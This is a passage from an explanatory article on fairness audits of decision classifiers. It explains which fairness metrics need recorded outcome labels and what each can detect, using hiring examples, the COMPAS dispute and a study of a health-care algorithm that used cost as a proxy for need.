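# Fairness metrics that use recorded outcomes and metrics that do not: what each lets an audit detect

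## What a fairness audit measures

A fairness audit examines how a decision system treats different groups of people. The system is usually a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes using recorded facts about each one. Lenders use classifiers to decide on credit applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and employers to pick candidates for interview. The auditor splits the classifier's decisions by sex, ethnicity or another legally protected characteristic, computes the same statistic for each group and compares the results.

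Researchers have proposed dozens of such statistics, called fairness metrics, which often give conflicting results for the same classifier. They also need different data. Some use only the decisions, such as the share of men and the share of women whom an employer invited. Others compare the decisions with recorded outcomes, such as who repaid a loan or who proved able to do the job. These records are often late, incomplete or disputed, so an auditor has to know which metrics rely on them.

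### A classifier that screens job applicants

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications, 1,000 from men and 1,000 from women, and uses a classifier to choose whom to interview. The classifier computes a *score*, S, between 0 and 100 from each application. The employer sets a *threshold* of 60 and invites everyone who scores 60 or more. The *decision*, Ŷ, equals 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection. The *group*, A, is the applicant's sex. Audits often involve more than two groups, but two are enough to define the terms.

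To check the classifier, the employer has a panel of recruiters read all 2,000 applications, without seeing the classifier's scores, and mark each applicant as qualified or unqualified. Their mark is the *recorded label*, Y, which equals 1 for "qualified". The employer wants to know whether each applicant would do the job well, which is the *intended outcome*, Y*. Nobody can observe Y* for all 2,000 applicants, because most will never work there. The recruiters' marks may differ from Y*, and may do so more often for women than for men. When an auditor counts the classifier's "errors" in this file, they are counting its disagreements with the recruiters.

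The same gap appears in real data. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, analyzes US credit scores that the Federal Reserve published. One would expect a credit score to predict default, which has no single definition. The Federal Reserve's label recorded whether a person had fallen 90 days or more behind on an account, or had acquired a public-record item or a new collection account, within a set period. This label is a reasonable stand-in for default.

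### The confusion matrix

A *confusion matrix* counts how often each decision occurs with each label. The employer's file gives one matrix for men and one for women (the numbers are invented).

| | Men, qualified | Men, unqualified | Women, qualified | Women, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited (Ŷ = 1) | 400 true positives | 100 false positives | 240 true positives | 140 false positives |
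| Rejected (Ŷ = 0) | 100 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 60 false negatives | 560 true negatives |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |

Nearly every group metric is a ratio of these counts. With TP, FP, FN and TN for the four kinds of cell, the main ones are:

| Rate | Meaning here | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | Share of all applicants whom the recruiters marked qualified | (TP + FN) / all | 50% | 30% |
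| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the classifier selected | (TP + FP) / all | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | Share of qualified applicants who got an invitation | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants who got an invitation | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | Share of invited applicants whom the recruiters marked qualified | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 63% |
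| Negative predictive value | Share of rejected applicants whom the recruiters marked unqualified | TN / (TN + FN) | 80% | 90% |

The *impact ratio*, the women's selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.76. The *false discovery rate*, one minus precision, is 20% for men and 37% for women.

The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have true positives in the numerator, but their denominators differ. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes them by population, with the true and false positive rates describing people selected by their label and precision describing people selected by the decision. A rejected candidate who thinks she is qualified will care about the true positive rate, while a manager who interviews the shortlisted candidates will notice precision.

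The meaning of "positive" also depends on the setting. In hiring, the positive decision is the one applicants want. A lender who predicts default usually codes default as the positive class, so a false positive is a borrower who would have repaid but whom the lender turns away. An auditor should write down what Ŷ = 1 means before comparing anything.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most group metrics are versions of three criteria, which *Classification* states as claims about statistical independence. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same value of".

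*Independence*, Ŷ ⊥ A, requires the decision to be unrelated to group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal selection rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman), which is better known as *demographic parity*. The employer's classifier fails this condition because it selects 50% of men and 38% of women.

*Separation*, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, requires the decision to be independent of group given the label. The label serves as a measure of merit, so the classifier may select more men than women as long as the difference comes entirely from the labels. For a yes-or-no decision, separation means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, a condition called *equalized odds*. *Equal opportunity* is a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. The employer's classifier satisfies both.

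*Sufficiency*, Y ⊥ A | S, requires the label to be unrelated to group once the score is known. Among applicants who scored 70, the recruiters should have marked the same share of men and of women as qualified. *Calibration* by group also requires that share to equal the score, 70%. The difference is small because one conversion table can make any score that satisfies sufficiency calibrated for both groups. The table replaces each score with the share of applicants with that score who were marked as qualified, which is the same for men and women.

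An auditor can apply sufficiency to the decision instead of the score, and may get a different answer. For the decision, sufficiency means equal precision and equal negative predictive value, and the employer's classifier has neither. Its score could still be calibrated for both sexes if most of the invited women scored just above 60 while many of the invited men scored far higher. An auditor who is told that a system is "calibrated" therefore learns little about the precision of its decisions.

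The employer's classifier passes separation and fails independence, and arithmetic leaves it little choice. Write p for a group's recorded base rate. Then

selection rate = (true positive rate × p) + (false positive rate × (1 − p)).

If two groups share both error rates but differ in p, their selection rates differ by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, times the difference in p. Here that is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the 12-point gap between men and women. The selection rates would be equal only if the classifier invited qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless for telling them apart. Precision is the true positive rate times p, divided by the selection rate, so it also differs between the groups unless the classifier makes no false positives or no true positives. Independence and sufficiency conflict for a similar reason. Selection rate, precision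 and negative predictive value together determine the base rate, so groups that match on all three must have the same p.

This conflict lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected to racial differences in the tool's false positive rates. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, answered that the scores were calibrated within each group. Both claims could be true because false positive rates and calibration measure different things.

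An experiment on real records also gave mixed results. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, trained a standard statistical classifier on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. The classifier predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, so it failed demographic parity. Among applicants whose recorded credit was good, it predicted good credit for 86% of each sex. Precision was also nearly equal, at 73% for men and 74% for women. But among applicants whose recorded credit was bad, it predicted good credit for 70% of the men and 55% of the women. An auditor could make the first comparison with the classifier's predictions, but the other three also required each applicant's recorded credit.

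### Does the formula contain Y?

When group, label and decision each take two values, the three criteria depend on only eight numbers, which in the running example are the cells of the confusion matrices. Without the recruiters' marks, the eight cells merge into four: 500 men invited and 500 rejected, and 380 women invited and 620 rejected. An auditor can compute the selection rates and the impact ratio from these four numbers, but no other rate in the table above.

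A metric is *target-dependent* if its formula contains Y, the recorded outcome, and *target-independent* if it does not. The demographic parity difference is target-independent. In Fairlearn, an open-source library for fairness measurement, the function that computes this metric takes a column of true labels as its first input, but the library's documentation, *Common fairness metrics*, notes that the metric ignores them.

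| Metric | What it compares | Y in the formula? | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rates | No | Independence |
| Impact ratio | Selection rates, as a ratio | No | Independence |
| Conditional demographic parity | Selection rates among people alike in some chosen respect | No | Independence, within strata |
| Paired test | Decisions on two inputs that differ only in a sign of group | No | None |
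| Counterfactual fairness | A person's decision, and the decision had their group been different | No | None |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rates | Yes | Separation |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates | Yes | Separation |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | Yes | Separation |
| Predictive parity | Precision | Yes | Sufficiency |
| Calibration by group | Share of positive labels at each score | Yes | Sufficiency |
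| Overall accuracy equality | Share of decisions that match the label | Yes | None |

To test conditional demographic parity, the auditor picks a variable W, such as years of experience, and compares selection rates among people with the same W (Ŷ ⊥ A | W). According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), legal scholars introduced this metric to fit the standard of evidence at the European Court of Justice. It has the same form as separation, with W in place of Y, so it does not require labels, but the auditor must still decide which reasons for a difference are legitimate. If an employer discriminates by demanding a degree that the job does not need, an auditor who conditions on degrees will not detect the discrimination.

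The online tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* applies conditional parity to made-up hiring data. The classifier selected 23% of men and 15% of women. Among applicants with the top test score, it selected 56% of men and 35% of women, so test scores did not explain the gap. Splitting the data by test score left only 22 non-binary applicants with the top score, too few for a reliable rate.

Paired tests and counterfactual fairness fall outside the three criteria because they need data that records of past decisions don't contain. In a paired test, the auditor sends the classifier the same application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compares the two decisions. Chockler and Halpern (2021) define fairness similarly for a bank's lending software. They require the outcome to stay the same when the sensitive variables change and the variables the bank may use are held fixed.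 This condition applies to the outcome itself, not just its probability.

Counterfactual fairness goes further, because the auditor has to work out what the whole application would have looked like if the applicant had been a man, who might also have studied other subjects or taken no career break. This requires a causal model of how sex affects everything else in the application. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) lists auditing as the use for counterfactual fairness, but warns that nobody can validate the model's assumptions in practice, because the counterfactual outcome never occurs. The auditor therefore doesn't need the unobservable Y*, but still relies on another quantity that can't be observed.

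A target-independent metric leaves the recorded outcome Y out of its formula, but it may still pick up the effects of problems in the recorded labels, because developers normally train a classifier on those labels and the problems can reappear in its decisions.

Few authors use the names "target-dependent" and "target-independent". Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, called the field's terminology "wildly inconsistent", and it has not settled since. Authors usually distinguish independence from separation and sufficiency, whose metrics rely on comparing outputs with target labels (*Fair Enough?*, 2023). Verma and Rubin sort metrics by whether they use only the predicted outcome or the actual outcome as well. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, use the terms "demography-aware" and "error-aware", and class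 three of the 15 non-causal group notions in their catalogue as demography-aware and 12 as error-aware. Kadıoğlu and Michalský (2024), in *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth*, mark whether each of six common metrics requires a label. Two of them, the difference and the ratio of selection rates, do not.

These schemes agree on most metrics but not all. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, list overall accuracy equality among the independence metrics, although computing accuracy requires labels. An auditor without labels should check each metric's formula rather than rely on its category.

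## What each kind of metric can and cannot detect

The equation that explained the 12-point gap between men and women adds the qualified applicants whom the classifier invites to the unqualified ones. With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and p for the recorded base rate, it reads:

selection rate = (TPR × p) + (FPR × (1 − p)).

Without labels, an auditor knows only the selection rate on the left side of the equation. The auditor needs labels to calculate the three numbers on the right, and very different sets of those numbers can produce the same selection rate. If the labels are wrong, the three numbers are usually wrong too, but they still combine to give the correct selection rate, because that is the share of people the classifier invited and doesn't depend on the labels.

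### Splitting a selection gap

With labels, an auditor can calculate how much of a selection gap comes from each number on the right. For two groups, numbered 1 and 2, Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove that

selection gap = p₁ × (TPR₁ − TPR₂) + (1 − p₁) × (FPR₁ − FPR₂) + (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR₂ − FPR₂).

We can split the gap between two groups' selection rates into parts due to differences in true positive rates, false positive rates and recorded base rates. To do this, we subtract one group's selection-rate equation from the other's, then add and subtract the selection rate that group 2 would have if it had group 1's base rate.

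Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, describe a hypothetical lender for which all three terms are nonzero. It approves 36 of 60 borrowers in an orange group and 12 of 40 in a blue group, a gap of 30 percentage points. Among borrowers who would repay, it approves 28 of 40 orange and 8 of 20 blue. Among those who would default, it approves 8 of 20 orange and 4 of 20 blue. With orange as group 1, the difference in true positive rates accounts for 20 points of the gap, the difference in false positive rates for 6.7 and the difference in base rates for 3.3. With blue as group 1, the same three parts are 15, 10 and 5 points. Both splits are correct, so an auditor who publishes one should say which group's base rate it uses.

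For the employer's classifier, the base-rate term accounts for the whole 12-point gap. In the German loan records, by contrast, Verma and Rubin's published rates imply that false positives account for about five of the six points by which the men's selection rate was higher.

The split is arithmetic and does not explain why the base rates differ. Recruiters who distrust career breaks may mark fewer women as qualified, and the base-rate term will include that effect as if it were a real difference between the applicants. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) divides the same selection gap by cause into the direct effect of group on the decision, the effect through things that group influences, such as career breaks, and the effect of causes that group and decision share. An auditor needs a causal model to calculate these parts, but only labels to calculate the arithmetic split.

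### Three cases with the same applicants

The next three cases differ only in what happens to the women. In each, 500 of the 1,000 men could do the job well, the recruiters mark exactly those 500 as qualified, and the classifier invites them.

In case 1, 500 of the women could also do the job well, but the recruiters overlook 200 of them, or 40%. The employer trains its classifier on the recruiters' marks, and the classifier reproduces them exactly. In case 2, only 300 of the women could do the job well. The recruiters identify them correctly, and the classifier invites them. In case 3, 500 of the women could do the job well and the recruiters find them all, but the classifier picks 500 women at random.

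| | Men, every case | Women, case 1: recruiters overlook 200 | Women, case 2: recruiters are right | Women, case 3: random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could do the job (Y* = 1) | 500 | 500 | 300 | 500 |
| Marked as qualified (Y = 1) | 500 | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| Invited (Ŷ = 1) | 500 | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Recorded true positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
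| Recorded false positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| True positive rate against Y* | 100% | 60% | 100% | 50% |

An auditor who works from the employer's file gets the same results in cases 1 and 2. The classifier selects 50% of men and 30% of women, an impact ratio of 0.6, and makes no recorded errors for either sex. The split attributes the whole 20-point gap to base rates. If the auditor could see Y*, the split for case 1 would instead attribute the whole gap to true positive rates, because the true base rates are both 50% and 0.5 × (100% − 60%) is 20 points. The split for case 2 would not change.

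The classifier therefore scores perfectly on every target-dependent metric in case 1, although it turns away 200 women who could do the job. Comparing selection rates reveals a gap, but the same gap appears in case 2, where the classifier has made no mistakes. No calculation on the file can distinguish the cases, because the files are identical. The auditor needs evidence about whether the labels are correct, such as a second panel's reading of the same applications.

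Evidence from outside the dataset can change the result of an audit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates, and the result looked close to parity on the usual measures. A disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ in a sign of group membership. The results of such a study do not depend on the employer's own records.

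An auditor who has no such evidence and still picks a metric is making an assumption about the labels. In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) work out which assumption supports which metric. They say that a classifier amplifies a disparity if its selection gap is larger than the gap in the intended outcome. If the groups do not differ in the intended outcome, as in case 1, any selection gap amplifies the disparity, and demographic parity is the right test. If the labels are accurate, as in case 2, equalized odds is enough, because equal error rates keep the selection gap no larger than the base-rate gap. They think neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, and they also model labels that are only partly biased.

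### The perfect-classifier test

In cases 1 and 2 the classifier matches the labels without error. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, use such a classifier to sort fairness metrics. They replace Ŷ with Y in a metric's formula and check whether the condition must then hold. If it must, they call the metric "bias preserving", because a classifier can satisfy it while reproducing any bias in the labels. Equal opportunity is bias preserving because a classifier that copies the labels has a true positive rate of 100% in every group, however biased the labels are. They call the other metrics "bias transforming".

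Wachter and colleagues apply the test to the 20 metrics in Verma and Rubin's survey and count 13 as bias preserving. Eleven of these pass unconditionally, including equalized odds, predictive parity, calibration and overall accuracy equality. All eleven have Y in their formulas, so they are target-dependent. Treatment equality, one of the eleven, compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups. A perfect classifier makes neither kind of error, so it satisfies this metric only if the auditor treats zero divided by zero as equal in both groups.

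The remaining two of the 13 are target-independent. *Fairness through unawareness* requires that the classifier not use group as an input. *Causal discrimination*, as Verma and Rubin call it, requires the same decision for two people who differ only in group, which a paired test checks. A perfect classifier satisfies both as long as it can predict the labels without explicitly using group. The seven metrics that a perfect classifier can violate, among them demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, are all target-independent.

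The two ways of sorting thus classify unawareness and paired tests differently. This matters in an audit because an auditor can run a paired test without labels, but a pass is only weak evidence that the classifier has not copied biased labels. In case 1, the classifier might ignore names and reject the 200 women because of their career breaks, so swapping a woman's name for a man's would not change its decision.

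Conditional demographic parity needs similar care, although Wachter and colleagues classify it as bias transforming. If an auditor compares men and women who received the same rating from the recruiters, the recruiters' bias affects the comparison even though Y does not appear in the formula.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and consider it an advantage that a perfect classifier always passes both. They have in mind labels such as whether a borrower actually defaulted, and argue that a predictor that matches the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory. Wachter and colleagues are concerned with labels such as past hiring decisions, and argue that EU law may require anyone who relies on them to justify doing so. The two groups agree on the mathematics but differ on how far an auditor can trust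 the label.

Demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever recorded base rates differ. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates (the share of each group that the classifier gets wrong) must add up to at least the gap in base rates. In case 2 the gap is 20 points. If the employer invited 400 men and 400 women, it would reject 100 men who could do the job and invite 100 women who could not, an error rate of 10% for each sex. In case 1 the same bound applies to the recorded errors, but these may not be real errors. If the employer also invited the 200 women whom the recruiters overlooked, its file would have a 20% error rate for women, even though everyone invited could do the job.

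### Equal selection rates with unequal errors

In case 3 the classifier selects half of each sex, so a comparison of selection rates shows no difference. But the classifier invites every qualified man and only half of the qualified women. Unequal true positive rates add 25 points to the men's advantage in selection rate, and unequal false positive rates subtract 25 points, so the total is zero. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without intent to discriminate, when developers have little or no training data for one group.

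Rivas and Frank prove that when two groups have equal selection rates, the gap in their true positive rates can take any value from −100 to 100 points, so comparing selection rates can miss even the largest gap. For example, suppose half of the men and half of the women are qualified, and a classifier invites every qualified man, every unqualified woman and nobody else. It selects half of each group, but its true positive rate is 100% for men and 0% for women.

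Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a less extreme example. A bank picks mortgage applications for closer review from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 would. One classifier selects 30% of each group, regardless of whether the applicants would repay on time. It is fair by every measure in the example but useless for predicting repayment. Another classifier also selects 30% of each group, including 70% of those who would repay on time in both groups. But among applicants who would not, it selects 10% of the experienced workers and 26% of the young ones. Both classifiers have the same selection rates, so an auditor would need repayment records to tell them apart. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ between groups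 before relying on demographic parity.

Reducing a selection gap can also reverse a gap in true positive rates. Rivas and Frank trained classifiers on census records of 45,222 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained the classifiers to withstand small manipulations of the input data, and in some runs they also limited the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. Without the limit, a small neural network's selection rate was 18 points higher for men than for women, and its true positive rate was 9 points higher. With a moderate limit, the selection rate was still 10 points higher for men, but the true positive rate was 9 points higher for women. These are averages over three runs, and the true-positive gap varied by about 5 points from run to run. In logistic regression, a simpler model, the reversed gap was only 3 points, which is within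 that variation. But as the limit tightened, the average gap changed sign in both models and at every strength of manipulation tested. An auditor who tracked only selection rates would have seen men's advantage shrink but missed that high-earning women had become more likely than high-earning men to receive the positive prediction.

Metrics that use labels can also miss large gaps, even when the labels are accurate. Yeom and Tschantz show that predictive parity, which they define as equal precision and equal negative predictive value, places no limit on how much a classifier can amplify a disparity. Suppose an employer invites 90% of men and 10% of women, and in both groups 51% of invited applicants and 50% of rejected applicants are qualified. Predictive parity holds, but 50.9% of men and 50.1% of women are qualified, so the employer has turned a difference of less than one point into a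 selection gap of 80 points. Comparing either selection rates or true positive rates would reveal the gap, since both are about 90% for men and 10% for women.

### Different systems with identical statistics

Independence, separation and sufficiency leave some questions unanswered even with accurate labels and unlimited data. All three are what Hardt and colleagues call *oblivious* tests, which use only the joint distribution of group, label and score, meaning how often each combination occurs. Their paper describes two situations that most people would judge differently and shows that no oblivious test can distinguish them.

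Two hypothetical lenders each serve two equally large groups, coded A = 1 and A = −1. Repayment is coded Y = 1 and default Y = −1. At both lenders, about 88% of group A = 1 and about 12% of group A = −1 repay.

The profiling lender knows each applicant's financial activity, X₂, which equals Y plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. It also knows a fact that reveals the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home. Its most accurate score is R = X₂ + A, so it adds a point for applicants in one group and subtracts a point for those in the other.

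The income lender looks only at income, X₃, which tends to be higher in the group A = 1. The chance of repayment is 1 / (1 + e^(−2X₃)). This lender's most accurate score is R = X₃, which does not use group membership.

Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of income so that every combination of group, label and score is equally common for both lenders. In the group A = 1, for example, the income lender's scores follow a mixture of two bell curves, one centered on 2 with a weight of 88% and one centered on 0 with a weight of 12%. The profiling lender gets the same mixture when it adds a point to the noisy activity of people who repay and people who default. Both lenders satisfy sufficiency and fail equalized odds by the same amount. An auditor who used any oblivious metric to call the profiling lender unfair would have to call the income lender unfair too.

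Subtracting A makes both scores satisfy equalized odds, but the effect differs between the two lenders. The profiling lender would be removing the adjustment it had made for group, while the income lender would be introducing one, scoring people in the group A = 1 lower than people in the other group with the same income.

Cases 1 and 2 were indistinguishable because nobody could observe Y*. Here the labels are correct, but the auditor doesn't know how the lender produced its score. A paired test can show this if the auditor can send applications to both systems. Changing only the home language on an application moves the profiling lender's score by two points and leaves the income lender's score unchanged. But the auditor still has to decide that home language is a sign of group and income is a legitimate reason for a decision. Hardt and colleagues say more generally that features are of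 little help until someone decides what they mean.

### Matching defects to metrics

An auditor can also miss a defect because the labels do not exist yet. As Wachter and colleagues note, anyone can check a deployed system for demographic parity, but without new labels they can say only that it satisfied equalized odds on earlier data. Lenders and employers often learn outcomes only for the people they accept, the setting that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies. An auditor can still compute precision, because it concerns only selected people, but would have to estimate true and false positive rates, which also depend on the outcomes of the people who were turned away.

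The table below lists what each metric would show in each situation. In case 3, if the classifier uses that sign to decide whom to treat at random, a paired test would find different decisions for about half of the pairs. The differences would favor men among qualified applicants and women among unqualified ones, so they would average to zero, and the auditor would have to count the mismatched pairs to detect them.

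| Situation | Selection rates | Paired test | True and false positive rates | Precision and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters overlook able women and the classifier copies them (case 1) | Gap, but the same as in case 2 | Gap only if the classifier uses the sign that the auditor changes | No gap | No gap |
| The groups really differ and the classifier is accurate (case 2, no defect) | Gap | No gap, if the classifier can predict without the sign | No gap | No gap |
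| The classifier picks well among men and at random among women (case 3) | No gap | Mismatched pairs, but no average gap | Gap | Gap |
| Selection rates are far apart although the groups are almost equally qualified and predictive values match | Gap | Gap only if the classifier uses the sign that the auditor changes | Gap | No gap in precision |
| The classifier adds points for group itself (profiling lender) | Gap, but the same as for the income lender | Gap | Gap, but the same as for the income lender | No gap in calibration |
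| Outcomes exist only for selected people | Can compute | Can compute | Cannot compute without estimates | Precision only, and calibration only for the scores of selected people |
| The classifier becomes less accurate for one group after deployment | Gap only if selection rates change | Usually no gap | Gap only after new labels arrive | Gap only after new labels arrive |

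## Examining the labels before choosing a metric

The employer's files in cases 1 and 2 are identical, so whether the classifier wronged anyone depends on whether the recruiters were right. An auditor should learn as much as possible about that before computing any metric. This means naming the intended outcome, then finding out who or what produced the recorded label, then testing whether the gap between outcome and label differs by group.

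The auditor and the system's owner write down the intended outcome without looking at the columns in the data. This commits the owner to a purpose against which the auditor can judge the label.

In the second step, the auditor traces how each value got into the column. The auditor reads the raters' instructions and the rule that turned records into yes or no labels, and lists the people who had to act before the value could be recorded. A hospital bill, for example, exists only if a patient sought care, a clinician provided it and someone sent an invoice. If one group faces more obstacles at any of these steps, its bills will understate its illness.

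The third step is to check for *label bias*, meaning errors in the recorded labels that differ between groups. Many labels can be wrong without favoring any group, so a single error rate for the whole file does not show whether the labels are biased.

### Four ways a label becomes contested

Informed people can dispute a label for four different reasons:

- It is a proxy, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. A hospital may use medical costs to represent illness, and a court may use arrests to represent offending.
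- It is a past human decision. An employer may train a hiring classifier on the ratings that supervisors gave earlier recruits.
- It exists only for some people. A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.
- Informed raters disagree about it. Two moderators may read the same comment, and only one may call it toxic.

A label can have several of these problems at once. The recruiters' marks, for example, are human decisions, and a second panel might dispute many of them. The type of problem affects which checks are possible. If the label is a proxy, other records may contain a better measure. If it is a human decision, other people can make the decision again. If the outcome never occurred, no check on the file can recover it, and if raters disagree, there may be no single right answer.

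### A health-care score that passed on cost and failed on illness

US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Many use commercial algorithms to choose the patients, and by industry estimates these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted, along with patients' later bills and medical records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get.

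The hospital wanted to enroll the patients who would benefit most from the program. Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The algorithm's developers used cost to represent need. Each year the algorithm predicted patients' total medical spending for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

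The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. With R for the score and Y for an outcome, Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

or in words, whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome. This is a form of calibration by group. They asked it once with cost as Y and once with health, which they measured by the number of active chronic conditions and by blood pressure and laboratory tests.

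| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost at every level, but not for illness. Black patients at the threshold for automatic enrollment had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients at the threshold, and at any given score they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

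Both results arise because the label measured spending, and among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but insured people can still lack transport, time off work or trust in their doctors, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. The hospital's bills recorded spending accurately but were a biased record of need, so a model that predicted them well had to reproduce that bias.

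An audit that used cost as the label would therefore have passed the algorithm. Audits without labels would not have caught the problem either. A paired test that changed only the patient's race could not have changed the score, because race was not an input. A comparison of selection rates would have suggested that the algorithm favored Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. An auditor had to know how sick the patients were to see that this rate was too low.

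Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the shortfall with a simulation. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models, identical except for the label, on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

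| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly on the usual measures of predictive quality, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first to the last. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, and kept the rest of the training process the same, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

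Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice of label because the programs exist partly to save money. But they also point out that the programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and increase some other spending, such as primary care. Total cost is therefore an imprecise label even for an owner who cares only about money. Whether it is the right label depends on the program's purpose, so an auditor needs the owner's written statement of the intended outcome before deciding whether the score passed.

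### Reliability and construct validity

Social scientists have methods for measuring things they cannot observe, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these methods to fairness audits in *Measurement and Fairness*. They call an unobservable quantity, such as need for care or a teacher's effectiveness, a *construct*. A measurement of a construct should have *reliability*, which roughly means that repeating it gives the same result, and *construct validity*, which means that it captures the intended construct.

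Jacobs and Wallach emphasize test-retest reliability, which is how stable a measurement stays over time when the thing it measures has not changed. They describe a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience whom a statistical model scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the score was probably measuring something else. An auditor can run the same check on the employer's labels by having recruiters assess some applications a second time.

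Medical costs do well on reliability, since insurers record them carefully. Validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. Five of them are easy to apply to costs as a label for need:

| Aspect | Question about the label | Medical costs |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people cost more on average |
| Content validity | Does it cover the construct and nothing else? | No, since costs also depend on access to care |
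| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the construct that researchers have already validated? | Partly, since costs rise with the number of illnesses |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid capturing other constructs? | No, since equally sick patients of different races have different costs |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Not equally, since patients with similar costs differ in health by race |

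The other two aspects are whether the label supports well-founded hypotheses about the construct and how its use affects people. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so an auditor should report how strong the evidence is on each aspect instead of declaring the label valid. They also warn that agreement between two measures is falsely reassuring if both have the same flaw, as when two risk scores are both trained on arrests.

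The same questions apply when software produces the labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to language models that judge text quality in place of human raters.

### Comparing the label with a second measure

The health-care study suggests that auditors can check any proxy by finding a second measure of the intended outcome and comparing the groups on it at equal values of the label. The employer could give a work-sample test to some men and women whom the recruiters marked as qualified. If the recruiters demand more of women, these women should score higher on the test than the men.

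This comparison can mislead when the intended outcome is more common in one group. Suppose recruiters mark 90% of able applicants and 10% of unable ones as qualified, regardless of sex, and 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women are able. They will mark 500 men, of whom 450 are able, and 340 women, of whom 270 are able. So 90% of the marked men are able but only 79% of the marked women, although the recruiters made errors at the same rates for both sexes.

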